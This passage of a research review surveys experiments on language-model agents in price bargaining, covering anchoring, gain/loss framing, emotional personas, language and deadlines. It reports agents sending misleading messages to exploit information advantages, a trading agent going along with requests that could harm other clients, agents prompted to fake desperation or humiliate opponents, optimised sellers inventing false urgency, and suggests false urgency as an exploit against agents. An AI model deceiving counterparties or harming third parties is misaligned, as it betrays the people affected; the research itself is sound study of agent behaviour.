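The tanh function runs from −1 to 1, so the curve runs between d − b and d + b, and the anchor, d, is the midpoint. A buyer whose curve rises from $220,000 to $230,000 has an anchor of $225,000 without having opened there. The human results also make little sense as first offers. In conversation, the median anchor was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If these were first offers, the typical buyer would have started by offering more than the typical seller was asking. Heddaya and colleagues show early offers as low as $170,000 from buyers and as high as $270,000 from sellers.

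In further games, Shah and colleagues varied each side's bargaining power, and the buyer prompts they print for those games set a target price of $225,000. The human buyers were told to get as close to $220,000 as possible. If the models' prompt in the main experiment also set a target of $225,000, that may be why their offers centred on that price.

The low anchor did not hurt the buyers either. In conversation, the median deal was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, a price that gives the buyer the whole surplus. It was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano, while people settled at $230,000. Each model also played the seller, and some sellers disclosed their minimum, so these prices do not show how much the buyer's anchor contributed.

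The games with unequal power are some evidence that the models stay at fixed numbers. The prompts described, for instance, a seller in a recession who wanted to sell at any cost, or a buyer with several similar houses to choose from. Anchors for GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini buyers mostly stayed at about $225,000. But the reservation values also stayed the same in all six scenarios, so it isn't clear how much a good negotiator should have changed its anchor.

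### When only one side knows the other's limit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) provide much better evidence on how agents choose an opening price in *Used Car Salesbots*, because they controlled what each agent knew. A buyer and a seller bargain over a cheap household item, such as a kilogram of rice, for up to six rounds. In each round, both submit a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Each agent chooses its opening price before seeing any offer, so the other's price cannot have influenced it.

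The four information conditions differ in who knows both reservation values: both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. Each agent always knows its own value. An agent that does not know the other side's value is given a range and told that every value in it is equally likely. For the rice, the range is $1.20 to $2.10 for the seller's minimum and $2.10 to $3.00 for the buyer's maximum.

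Each of five models played 80 games against itself in every condition, for a total of 1,600 games. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed talks as zero. At least 97.5% of games in every condition ended in a deal, so the seller got nearly all of the remaining surplus.

| Model | Both know | Only seller knows | Only buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
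| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% | 40.4% |

The side that knew less did better in every model. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because an informed seller can demand a price just below the buyer's maximum and refuse to move. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use the theory's predictions only as a rough guide, since they come from related games. The effect is large for the Claude models but very small for Qwen3.5-9B as an uninformed buyer, whose share was about two percentage points higher than when both sides knew everything.

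The offers in the next table show how this happened. Each is given as the share of the surplus the agent would get at that price, so a value of 1 is the other side's exact limit and anything higher lies beyond it. The figures are averages over the five models, calculated from the differences Miceli-Barone and colleagues report.

| Agent | Opening | Total concession | Last offer |
|---|---|---|---|
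| Buyer, both know | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Seller, both know | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Uninformed buyer | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Informed seller | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Uninformed seller | 1.46 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Informed buyer | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

In a hypothetical sale of rice, the seller's minimum is $1.65, the buyer's maximum is $2.55, and only the seller knows both. If both behave as the models do on average, the buyer opens at $1.39 and the seller at $2.39. The buyer then goes up to $1.97 and the seller comes down to $1.94, so they trade at about $1.96. The buyer makes the larger concession but still gets about two thirds of the $0.90 surplus, because it opened much further from its own limit than the seller did.

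### An anchored opening or a soft opponent?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues propose two causes that work together. One is that the uninformed agent anchors on the range it has for the other side's limit. Its typical opening was about a fifth of the way into that range from the end that favoured it. Uninformed buyers opened beyond the opponent's true limit 66% of the time and uninformed sellers 71% of the time, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew everything.

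Those percentages mostly follow from where in the range the agents opened, rather than from poor judgement. If the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between $1.20 and $2.10, an opening of $1.38 has an 80% chance of being below it. Such an opening also carries little risk, since delay does not reduce the payoffs and the opponent almost never leaves. The models sometimes described opening this way as a deliberate tactic. In one game over a loaf of bread where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller privately wrote that it would "open high near the top of the buyer's prior range to anchor". It asked for $3.20 when the buyer's maximum was $2.64 and its own minimum was $1.32, and it sold at $2.30, keeping about three quarters of the surplus.

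The other proposed cause is that the informed agent bargains less hard. Compared with negotiations where both sides knew everything, it opened slightly less aggressively, conceded more, and made last offers that were less favourable to itself, by 0.13 of the surplus for sellers and 0.21 for buyers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that it settles because it knows that a mutually beneficial deal exists. This can't be the whole explanation, because the seller's range always ends where the buyer's begins, so the uninformed agent can also work out that such a deal exists. Only the informed agent knows its opponent's exact limit, and it usually opened just inside that limit. Knowing the limit may have limited what it asked for, although the rules allowed it to open as aggressively as its opponent did.

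Since the price is the midpoint of the last two offers, we can roughly divide the effect between the two sides. With an informed seller, the buyer's last offer was 0.12 better for the buyer than when both sides knew everything, and the seller's was 0.13 worse for the seller. With an informed buyer, the corresponding figures were 0.18 and 0.21. So each side accounts for about half of the shift. This split isn't a causal estimate, because each agent responds to the other's prices after the first round, and an extreme opening by one side could have caused some of the other's concessions.

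The informed agents did try to exploit their information advantage in their messages. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty between 1.01 and 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading without technically lying. It rated the uninformed agents as slightly trusting, at 2.25 to 2.69. A second judge, GLM 5.2, also rated the informed agents as misleading but rated several of the uninformed buyers as slightly sceptical. The misleading messages did not get the informed side a better price.

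To test whether the messages mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment for GPT-5.2 with agents that saw only each other's offers. When only the seller knew both limits, the average price was below the equal split by 17.8% of the surplus with messages and 9.5% without them. When only the buyer knew both limits, the price was above the equal split by 7.3% with messages and 5.6% without them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The uninformed side still came out ahead in both cases, so the offers alone can produce the effect. The test covers only one model, and its results vary between runs. In the main experiment, the informed-buyer condition with messages put the price 12.6% above the equal split, compared with 7.3% here.

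The result may not generalise for other reasons too. Each model played only against itself, so one that opened with an extreme price when uninformed always faced a copy that conceded easily when informed. A firmer opponent might have ignored the opening and held its price. The effect also did not appear in Qwen3-8B, the older and smaller model used as the starting point for the fine-tuning experiment. Its seller got more than half of the surplus in all four conditions.

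### When an anchor helps the agent that holds it

If the uninformed agents were anchored, the anchoring made money for their principals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this with the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. An agent that doesn't know how little the other side can accept has no particular compromise to aim for, so its ignorance works like a commitment to a tough position.

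In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, extreme openings were also associated with good results. The most successful of the five models opened far above cost as a seller, then conceded enough to close. It had the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer. But the models differ in much more than their openings, and the prompt had recommended opening aggressively.

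Removing an anchor therefore may not improve the deals an agent makes for its principal. An agent that stops opening near the edge of the plausible range may judge the counterparty more accurately but earn less. Giving the agent better information could also reduce its earnings if it then treats the counterparty's limit as the most it can ask for.

The advantage probably depends on how safe it is to open with an extreme offer. In the rice example, the buyer can start at $1.39 knowing that a deal is possible and that the seller knows this too. If the two ranges overlapped, the seller could take the same offer as a sign that the buyer's maximum was below its own minimum, and end the talks. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not test overlapping ranges. They also left for later work the best test of whether the range is an anchor, which is to widen or narrow it and see whether the opening prices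 move with it.

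## Framing as gain or loss, and other effects of wording

The usual explanation for framing effects in people is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and pay less attention to where it leaves them overall. A common version of its value function, for an outcome x dollars above or below the reference point, is

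v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The numbers are Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for a typical participant. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. The exponent makes each additional dollar gained or lost matter a little less than the one before.

Suppose the bicycle buyer, whose maximum is $1,000, hopes to pay $600. A price of $700 can then be described as either "$300 saved" or "$100 over your target".

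| Price | Compared with the maximum | Value | Compared with the target | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $300 saved | 151 | $100 over | −129 |
| $750 | $250 saved | 129 | $150 over | −185 |

The buyer's real gain at $700 is $300 under either description. But going up by another $50 lowers the subjective value of the deal by 22 units if the buyer thinks in gains and by 56 if the buyer thinks in losses, so a buyer who thinks in losses should concede more reluctantly.

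That buyer should also be readier to gamble on a better offer. If refusing $700 leads to a final price of $600 or $800 with equal probability, the gamble is worth 150 on average when compared with the maximum, slightly less than the 151 from accepting. Compared with the target, it is worth −119, which is better than −129, so the buyer holds out. (This leaves out the theory's separate adjustment for how people weigh probabilities.)

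### Gain and loss frames among human negotiators

Experiments on people mostly support the prediction about concessions. Neale and Bazerman (1992), in *Negotiating Rationally*, describe a 1985 experiment in which participants bargained over five issues as representatives of management or labour. The researchers told half of them that any concession from their initial offer was a loss to the people they represented, and the other half that any improvement on the current contract was a gain. Negotiators with the loss frame conceded less, reached fewer agreements and thought the outcomes less fair than those with the gain frame did.

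These instructions may have done more than redescribe the payoffs, because a negotiator told that concessions are losses to the principal could reasonably take this as a request to concede less.

Another experiment from the same period avoids most of this problem. Participants sold refrigerators at a fixed price of $8,000, and the buyer wanted them to cover $2,000 in expenses such as shipping. Some sellers were told to maximise net profit and others to minimise expenses, which are equivalent goals when the price is fixed. Sellers who thought about profit conceded more, completed more deals and earned more in total, but those who thought about expenses earned more per deal. A loss frame can therefore raise the principal's earnings per deal while reducing total earnings.

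The other side's frame also affects how people negotiate. In *Gain and loss frames in bilateral negotiation* (de Dreu, 1993), participants sold to a programmed buyer whose messages described its concessions as either reducing its gains or increasing its losses. In *Effects of gain-loss frames in negotiation* (1994), a study of 107 students, participants demanded more and conceded less when the opponent had a loss frame. *The Influence of Own Cognitive and Other's Communicated Gain or Loss Frame* (de Dreu, Emans and van de Vliert, 1992), an earlier experiment, found this effect only among negotiators who had started with a gain frame. De Dreu concluded that negotiators who stress their losses to win sympathy may make their opponents tougher.

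Loss aversion does not explain all of this. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. In the loss version, each player might start with $10 and the pair must divide a loss of $10, but if the responder rejects the split, both lose their full $10. The final payoffs are the same as in an ordinary game over $10. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) pooled 33 studies of ultimatum games and a related sharing game, and found that responders demanded significantly more when sharing losses. Loss aversion should have the opposite effect, making responders accept worse splits, because rejection in the loss version brings the largest possible loss.

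In their model, the smallest share of a sum w that a responder accepts is

αw / (θ/ρ + 2α)

Here α is the responder's dislike of getting less than the other player, θ is loss aversion, and ρ is how much stronger the dislike of inequality becomes when losses are at stake. In the ordinary game, θ/ρ is replaced by 1. With $10 to split and α at 0.5, the least the responder accepts in the ordinary game is $2.50. In the loss version, this minimum falls to $1.67 if θ is twice ρ and rises to $3.33 if ρ is twice θ. The pooled result fits the case where unfairness matters more than loss aversion.

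### The missing test on models that bargain

No published experiment appears to have had language models bargain over a price with fixed payoffs while changing only the gain or loss wording. Such an experiment would need a pure frame, meaning two descriptions that the listener could work out from each other. A buyer's agent that knows its maximum and its target can turn "$300 saved" into "$100 over your target" by subtraction, so the buyer could use either phrase without telling it anything new. If the seller used the same words, they would reveal that the seller knew the buyer's private figures, so a pure frame from the seller would have to use public numbers, such as the asking price.

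*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) comes closest to testing gain and loss framing in negotiations, but it uses auctions. Three bidders each submit a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, so any departure is a measurable mistake. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B with item values from $0 to $49. On average, the models bid $2.67 below value with the ordinary rules, $2.51 below with a gain frame and $3.44 below with a loss frame.

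The $0.93 difference between the frames is about 4% of the average item value. The prompts also went a little beyond framing. The loss frame advised bidders to "think carefully about what you might lose", and the gain frame told them they could not lose money, which is true only if they never bid above value. Explicitly telling bidders to be risk-averse had a larger effect, with bids $4.71 below value. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made errors, and more capable models already bid close to value.

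The loss frame had a larger effect on a trading agent in *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026). With the same trading instructions, the agent went along with 15 of 60 requests from a counterparty under a loss framing and 6 of 60 under a gain framing. The requests concerned trades that could harm other clients, so going along with them differs from conceding on price. Still, the loss frame made this agent more compliant, whereas it makes human negotiators less so. It would be risky to assume that a frame shifts a model's behavior in the same direction in every setting.

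Bianchi and colleagues tested a purely numerical change of description in price bargaining by multiplying the seller's cost, the buyer's maximum and the buyer's money by the same constant. The currency was invented and had no value outside the game, so the change was like quoting a price in cents instead of dollars. Yet as the numbers grew, GPT-4 agents agreed on prices that were a smaller fraction of the buyer's money, which favoured the buyer. The researchers also raised the sum in an ultimatum game, and the first player got almost 79% when there was $10 billion to divide. That result is less clearly a mistake, because dollars have value outside the game and the second player would give up about $2 billion by refusing.

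### Framing in single choices

Most framing tests on language models involve one choice and no counterparty. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four scenarios, such as an outbreak that threatens 600 people. In the gain version, the safe option saves 200 people for certain, and the risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In the loss version, the same safe option is described as 400 certain deaths. Before choosing, a model could read up to a set number of cards with further details about the options.

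The table shows how much less often each model chose the safe option under loss wording, in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

An agent in a negotiation usually has more information than a two-sentence scenario provides, so the smaller gaps with cards may be more relevant to bargaining. But the cards mostly counted against the risky option, and models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording. Any general push towards safety would therefore narrow the gap, even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording. The prompt format also changed between no cards and two. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was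 larger with four cards than with none, so extra information can't be relied on to reduce it.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students. When the students opened at most one card before deciding, the gap was 19 points, smaller than for any model without cards. This comparison is rough because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and never saw the same topic in both frames.

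All six models answered directly, without reasoning at length first. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that this affects how sensitive models are to framing. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, worded as gains or losses. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost unaffected by the wording and mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Conversational models were highly sensitive to it, considerably more than people were. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, but it gives some reason to expect weaker framing effects in negotiators that run on reasoning models.

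Researchers disagree about whether prospect theory describes models' choices. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues that models acquired human framing effects along with human language, and that the effects depend on the scenario. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that the theory fits some models acceptably but not others. Even where it fits, replacing numerical probabilities with equivalent words can change both the choices and the fitted parameters. If a model's loss aversion changes when "70%" becomes "likely", it is not a stable trait that could predict the model's concessions in a negotiation.

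When every outcome is a loss, doubling the loss-aversion factor has the same effect on predicted choices as making the model choose less randomly. Ge and colleagues therefore used a version of the theory without a separate loss-aversion factor as their main specification.

### Desperate, cunning and angry negotiators

Wording also affects how a negotiator comes across. In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues told one GPT-4 agent to play a character and gave its GPT-4 opponent the ordinary prompt. One version of the instruction read "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to get more resources." The other told the agent to be cunning and to insult and humiliate its opponent. Each pairing played 80 games of each type.

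Pretending to be desperate raised payoffs by as much as 20%. In the ultimatum game, where the second player was given a persona, an agent with the ordinary prompt almost never got more than half of the money. An agent with the cunning persona got more than its opponent in 82% of the games that didn't end in a tie, where ties included games in which no money changed hands. With failed talks counted as zero, its average payoff was about 49 out of 100, nearly the same as without the persona.

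GPT-4's opponents offered more to a second player who begged, which is hard to explain as a sensible inference. Both players know the sum, and the second player gets nothing without a deal, so a truly desperate second player would accept less than usual. A first player who cared only about money should therefore offer less. The result looks more like a sympathetic response to pleading, although the persona may also have changed which splits the begging agent proposed or accepted.

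In price bargaining, evidence of the other side's need can justify either holding firm or conceding. If the bicycle seller proves that rent is due tomorrow and no other buyer is available, the seller will probably take less, so the buyer's agent should hold firm. If a buyer proves that they have only $650, a seller with a minimum of $400 may do well to come down. An agent's response is suspect only when the claim is unsupported or when the agent acts against its principal's interests. A kind principal might want the agent to pay more out of sympathy, but the principal should make that decision.

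Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, tested emotional personas on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model negotiated with itself over 350 products, with one of six emotional states for the buyer and one for the seller. In half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so even perfect agents would agree only half the time. The last column is the product of the other two, a rough average discount that counts failed talks as zero.

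| Buyer's emotion | Deal rate | Discount from retail price in completed deals | Discount over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fearful buyers rarely reached a deal, but they got the largest discounts when they did. Sadness, the nearest of these states to desperation, did not reproduce the earlier advantage. Angry buyers mostly ended the talks themselves, and 87% of their negotiations ended in rejection. The table therefore mainly shows how a persona changes the agent that has it, and gives little evidence of whether the counterparty gives way. Some of the instructions are also odd for a buyer. For example, the one for anger includes resisting "aggressive discount requests". However, a prompt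 with only the emotion's name gave consistent results.

The best evidence on how later models respond to manipulative wording comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents choose and pay businesses. Some businesses made up endorsements, exaggerated their popularity or tried to scare the agent away from competitors. Frontier models largely resisted these tactics. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses that claimed false authority or popularity. This is different from a framing effect because an agent that believes such claims has been deceived about the facts.

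### The same games in four languages

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) kept the rules and payoffs of three NegotiationArena games fixed and changed the language the agents spoke. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku played 4,320 games against each other in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi.

| Language | Ultimatum: deals | Ultimatum: first offer out of 100 | Sale: seller's gain out of 20 | Exchange: units traded |
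|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 | 7.1 | 16.1 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 | 8.2 | 18.7 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 | 7.9 | 18.8 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 | 8.2 | 18.6 |

In the ultimatum game, the drop in deals was statistically significant for Gujarati and Punjabi but not for Hindi. First offers in Punjabi were 5.4 points lower than in English, or about 0.4 standard deviations. In the price negotiation, the seller's share of the surplus was 36% in English and about 40% in the other languages, a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations that was not significant. The large gap between English and Korean prices in the cross-lingual study described earlier therefore did not recur with these languages and older models.

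In the exchange game, the agents swapped two kinds of resources and tried to end up with as many units as possible. All three Indian languages increased the number of units traded by a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The two players always had 60 units between them, so trading could not increase their combined total, and payoffs stayed near 30 each in every language. Sinha and colleagues nonetheless interpret the increase in trading as richer exploration in a cooperative task.

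The conditions also differ in slightly more than language. Agents in the other three conditions were told to "speak and bargain only in" the assigned language and to "negotiate accordingly", while the English agents were not. A model could take "accordingly" as an invitation to act out a national stereotype. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with two rewordings and a version written in the target language, deal rates were still lower in Gujarati and Punjabi, and first offers were still low in Punjabi. They did not report the same check for the price negotiation.

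## Deadlines and claims of urgency

In bargaining, the side that loses more by waiting is in the weaker position. Rubinstein calculated the size of this disadvantage in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). In his model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, with no limit on the number of rounds, and each round of delay makes the sum worth less to them. A player's discount factor, δ, is the fraction of the value that remains after one round, so a patient player has a δ close to 1.

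A player accepts a proposal if it is worth at least as much as waiting a round and making the next one. Let x be the share that the first player keeps when proposing, and y the share that the second player keeps when proposing. Each offers the other just enough to accept:

1 − x = δ₂ × y

1 − y = δ₁ × x

Solving these for x gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁ × δ₂)

In the bicycle sale, with $600 to divide and the seller proposing first, the formula gives these prices:

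| Seller's δ | Buyer's δ | Seller's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | $716 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% | $829 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% | $614 |

Swapping which side is more patient moves the price by more than $200, although neither side's reservation value changes. *Information Bargaining* (2025) restates the result and notes that when the players are equally patient, the first proposer's advantage disappears as both become very patient. The three-stage game in the first section is a short version of the same model. If that game could continue indefinitely, its first player would get 79 points instead of 84.

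The players in this model know each other's discount factors, so nobody gains by talking about urgency. A deadline that ends the talks for both sides at once doesn't by itself favour either of them. The advantage depends on who has more to lose and, as in the human experiments described earlier, who can make the last offer.

Evidence from a real market fits the general prediction. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

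### Patience written into the prompt

*GLEE* (2024) had language models play Rubinstein's game, with discount factors that the players knew in some versions and not in others. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the study of supply contracts mentioned earlier, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu told both agents both discount factors. The buyer and seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and their prompts defined utility as

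utility = profit × δ^(round − 1)

Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 240 times against a copy of itself. The benchmark in the table is what theory predicts for this game, in which only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low.

| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Buyer's predicted share | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51.3% |
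| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% |

The models favoured the more patient side when the difference in patience was large, but by much less than the theory predicts. Lowering the buyer's δ from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but it had almost no effect. People also resist lopsided splits in this game. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave human players unequal discount factors, found that fairness helped determine the outcome, along with rationality and learning.

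Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single driver of how the surplus was divided. They related the buyer's share to four factors: patience (the discount factors), the model's capability tier, the level of demand and who proposed first. Together these explained 15.4% of the variation (an R² of 0.154). Liang and Xu divided this figure among the factors with the Shapley method, which averages how much each factor adds across every order in which the factors could be added. Patience contributed 13.8 percentage points, or 90% of the explained variance. Capability contributed 1.3 points, demand 0.3 and who proposed first nothing.

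Patience therefore explains about 14% of all the variation, which is 90% of what the four factors explain. The company that made the model was not one of the four, although the buyer's average share ranged from 40% for OpenAI's models to 70% for Alibaba's. Patience mattered more than the company when the three companies' flagship models bargained with each other. The buyer got 46% of the surplus when its δ was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, and 81% when these values were reversed. Changing which company's model was the seller moved the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points.

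The agents were also slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. After discounting, they realised only about two thirds of the achievable surplus. Talks were shorter when discounting was steeper, averaging 2.63 rounds with an impatient buyer and 3.39 when both sides had a δ of 0.9. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompt, the average rose to 4.02.

The discount factors were part of the payoffs, so the agents were right to respond to them, and their main error was to respond too little. These results therefore don't show a bias towards conceding under time pressure.

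A principal can also put a discount factor (δ) in the prompt that differs from its true one. When the true δ was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned most as sellers with 0.9 in the prompt. When the true δ was 0.9, five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower figure, which the theory would not predict. Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings after seeing the results, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated.

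Overstating the seller's patience in this way amounts to a false claim that the buyer cannot doubt, because the buyer's prompt gives the same figure as a fact. In a real negotiation, the seller would have to make the claim itself, and the buyer might not believe it. The experiment did not test cases where one side hides its urgency.

### A clock the agents cannot see

A language model can read a discount factor in its prompt, but under a real deadline it doesn't know the time unless someone tells it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether models keep track of time without being told.

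Two copies of a model, one playing a hiring manager and the other a job candidate, negotiated seven terms of employment. Each had a private table of points and an outside option worth 4,500 points. Both could gain by trading concessions on some terms. For example, the starting date was worth up to 4,000 points to the manager and 1,200 to the candidate, and holiday was the other way round.

The talks could last 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message counted against that time as if spoken at 150 words per minute, so a 100-word message used 40 seconds, plus the time the model needed to produce it. The prompts explained the speaking rule.

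In the control condition, the prompt stated the time limit once, and GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, closed 12 of 300 deals (4%). In the second condition, each message from the other side also included a countdown, such as "(137 seconds left)", and the model closed 97 of 300 (32%). Among negotiations with a 360-second limit, the rate was 11% in the control condition and 56% with the countdown.

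The countdown had little effect on what the agents proposed. First offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides together in both conditions, and the talks contained about the same number of words. But the odds that an agent accepted an offer were 6.4 times higher with the countdown, for the same time limit and payoff to the recipient. Letting the time run out usually reduced the two sides' combined payoff, since the last offers were worth about 19,500 points on average to them together and their outside options only 9,000.

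When Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages instead of the time, to between five and nine in total, the same model closed 98% to 100% of deals, so poor bargaining skill doesn't explain the deals it missed under time limits. In each of the five negotiations that failed, one agent deliberately took its outside option. A message limit is easier to handle, though, because an agent can count messages, and a long message uses up no more of the limit than a short one.

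The simulated speaking time doesn't explain the result either. Without simulated speaking time, and with a 30-second limit, the countdown raised the closure rate from 1% to 84%. With a limit of two minutes or more, almost all the talks succeeded with or without the countdown.

The effect varied a lot across the ten model configurations. The table combines results from the three time limits, and its last column shows the control condition.

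| Model | Deals closed, limit stated once | Deals closed, countdown | Messages per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.3 |
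| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.9 |

Five of the ten differences were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The bottom six rows provide little evidence about whether a model notices time passing, because these configurations closed almost no deals even with a countdown (a floor effect).

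Sehgal and colleagues suggest that Claude's problem may be weak strategy. But the six configurations at the floor also sent the fewest messages, so they may simply have run out of time. With reasoning off, Claude wrote about 208 words per message, or 83 seconds of speaking time, which left time for about three messages to settle seven terms. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B used up their time on long private reasoning. Sehgal and colleagues report results under message limits only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, so the other models might have bargained well without a clock.

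Deal rates were also near zero in a second hiring scenario with eight terms, where GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals without a countdown and at most 5% with one.

### Reminders, estimates and an urgent phrase

In another version, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a fixed phrase, "(Deadline approaching--act with urgency.)". The phrase contained no information about how much time was left, and it appeared from the first reply, when most of the time remained. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed even more deals with it than with the countdown. The difference was statistically significant at 360 seconds and for the three time limits combined.

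In two further tests from May 2026, the researchers tried to find out why stating the time limit once works so badly. In one, they added a reminder of the total time to every message. In the other, they instructed agents in the prompt to estimate the time used from the number of words so far, and gave them the formula. They ran new baselines for each test because closure rates had shifted between batches.

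| Model | Limit stated once | Countdown | Limit repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 68.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3% | 23.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 28.0% | 16.3% |

| Model | Limit stated once | Countdown | Told to estimate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

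The reminder helped two models a little, so forgetting the time limit is at most a small part of the problem. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it estimated the time than when it read a countdown, which suggests that it can track time but usually doesn't unless told to.

With a 240-second deadline and no simulated speaking time, the same instruction cut GPT-5-mini's closure rate from 98% to 21%. The calculation itself may have taken too long, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

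At least for the models that could close deals at all, the passage of time had only a weak effect, but agents often responded strongly to words about time. This suggests that false claims of urgency could be a promising exploit, though the experiment did not test them. The phrase and the countdown came from the environment, so the agents had good reason to trust them. Both agents saw the same cue, so it gave neither an advantage.

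The main outcome was whether a deal closed, and closing one was usually good for both sides in this scenario. Sehgal and colleagues report the two sides' combined points but not how the deals divided them, so we can't tell whether urgency made either agent give up more. The study also had no human participants. People might miss many of the same deadlines if they heard the time limit once and had no clock.

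### Deadlines that the counterparty invents

Agents that learn to bargain for profit create false urgency on their own. *EvoEmo* (2025) used an optimisation procedure to search for emotional strategies that raised a seller's payoff. The resulting sellers threatened to raise the price if the buyer did not commit within five rounds, or reserved a good price for "immediate decision-makers".

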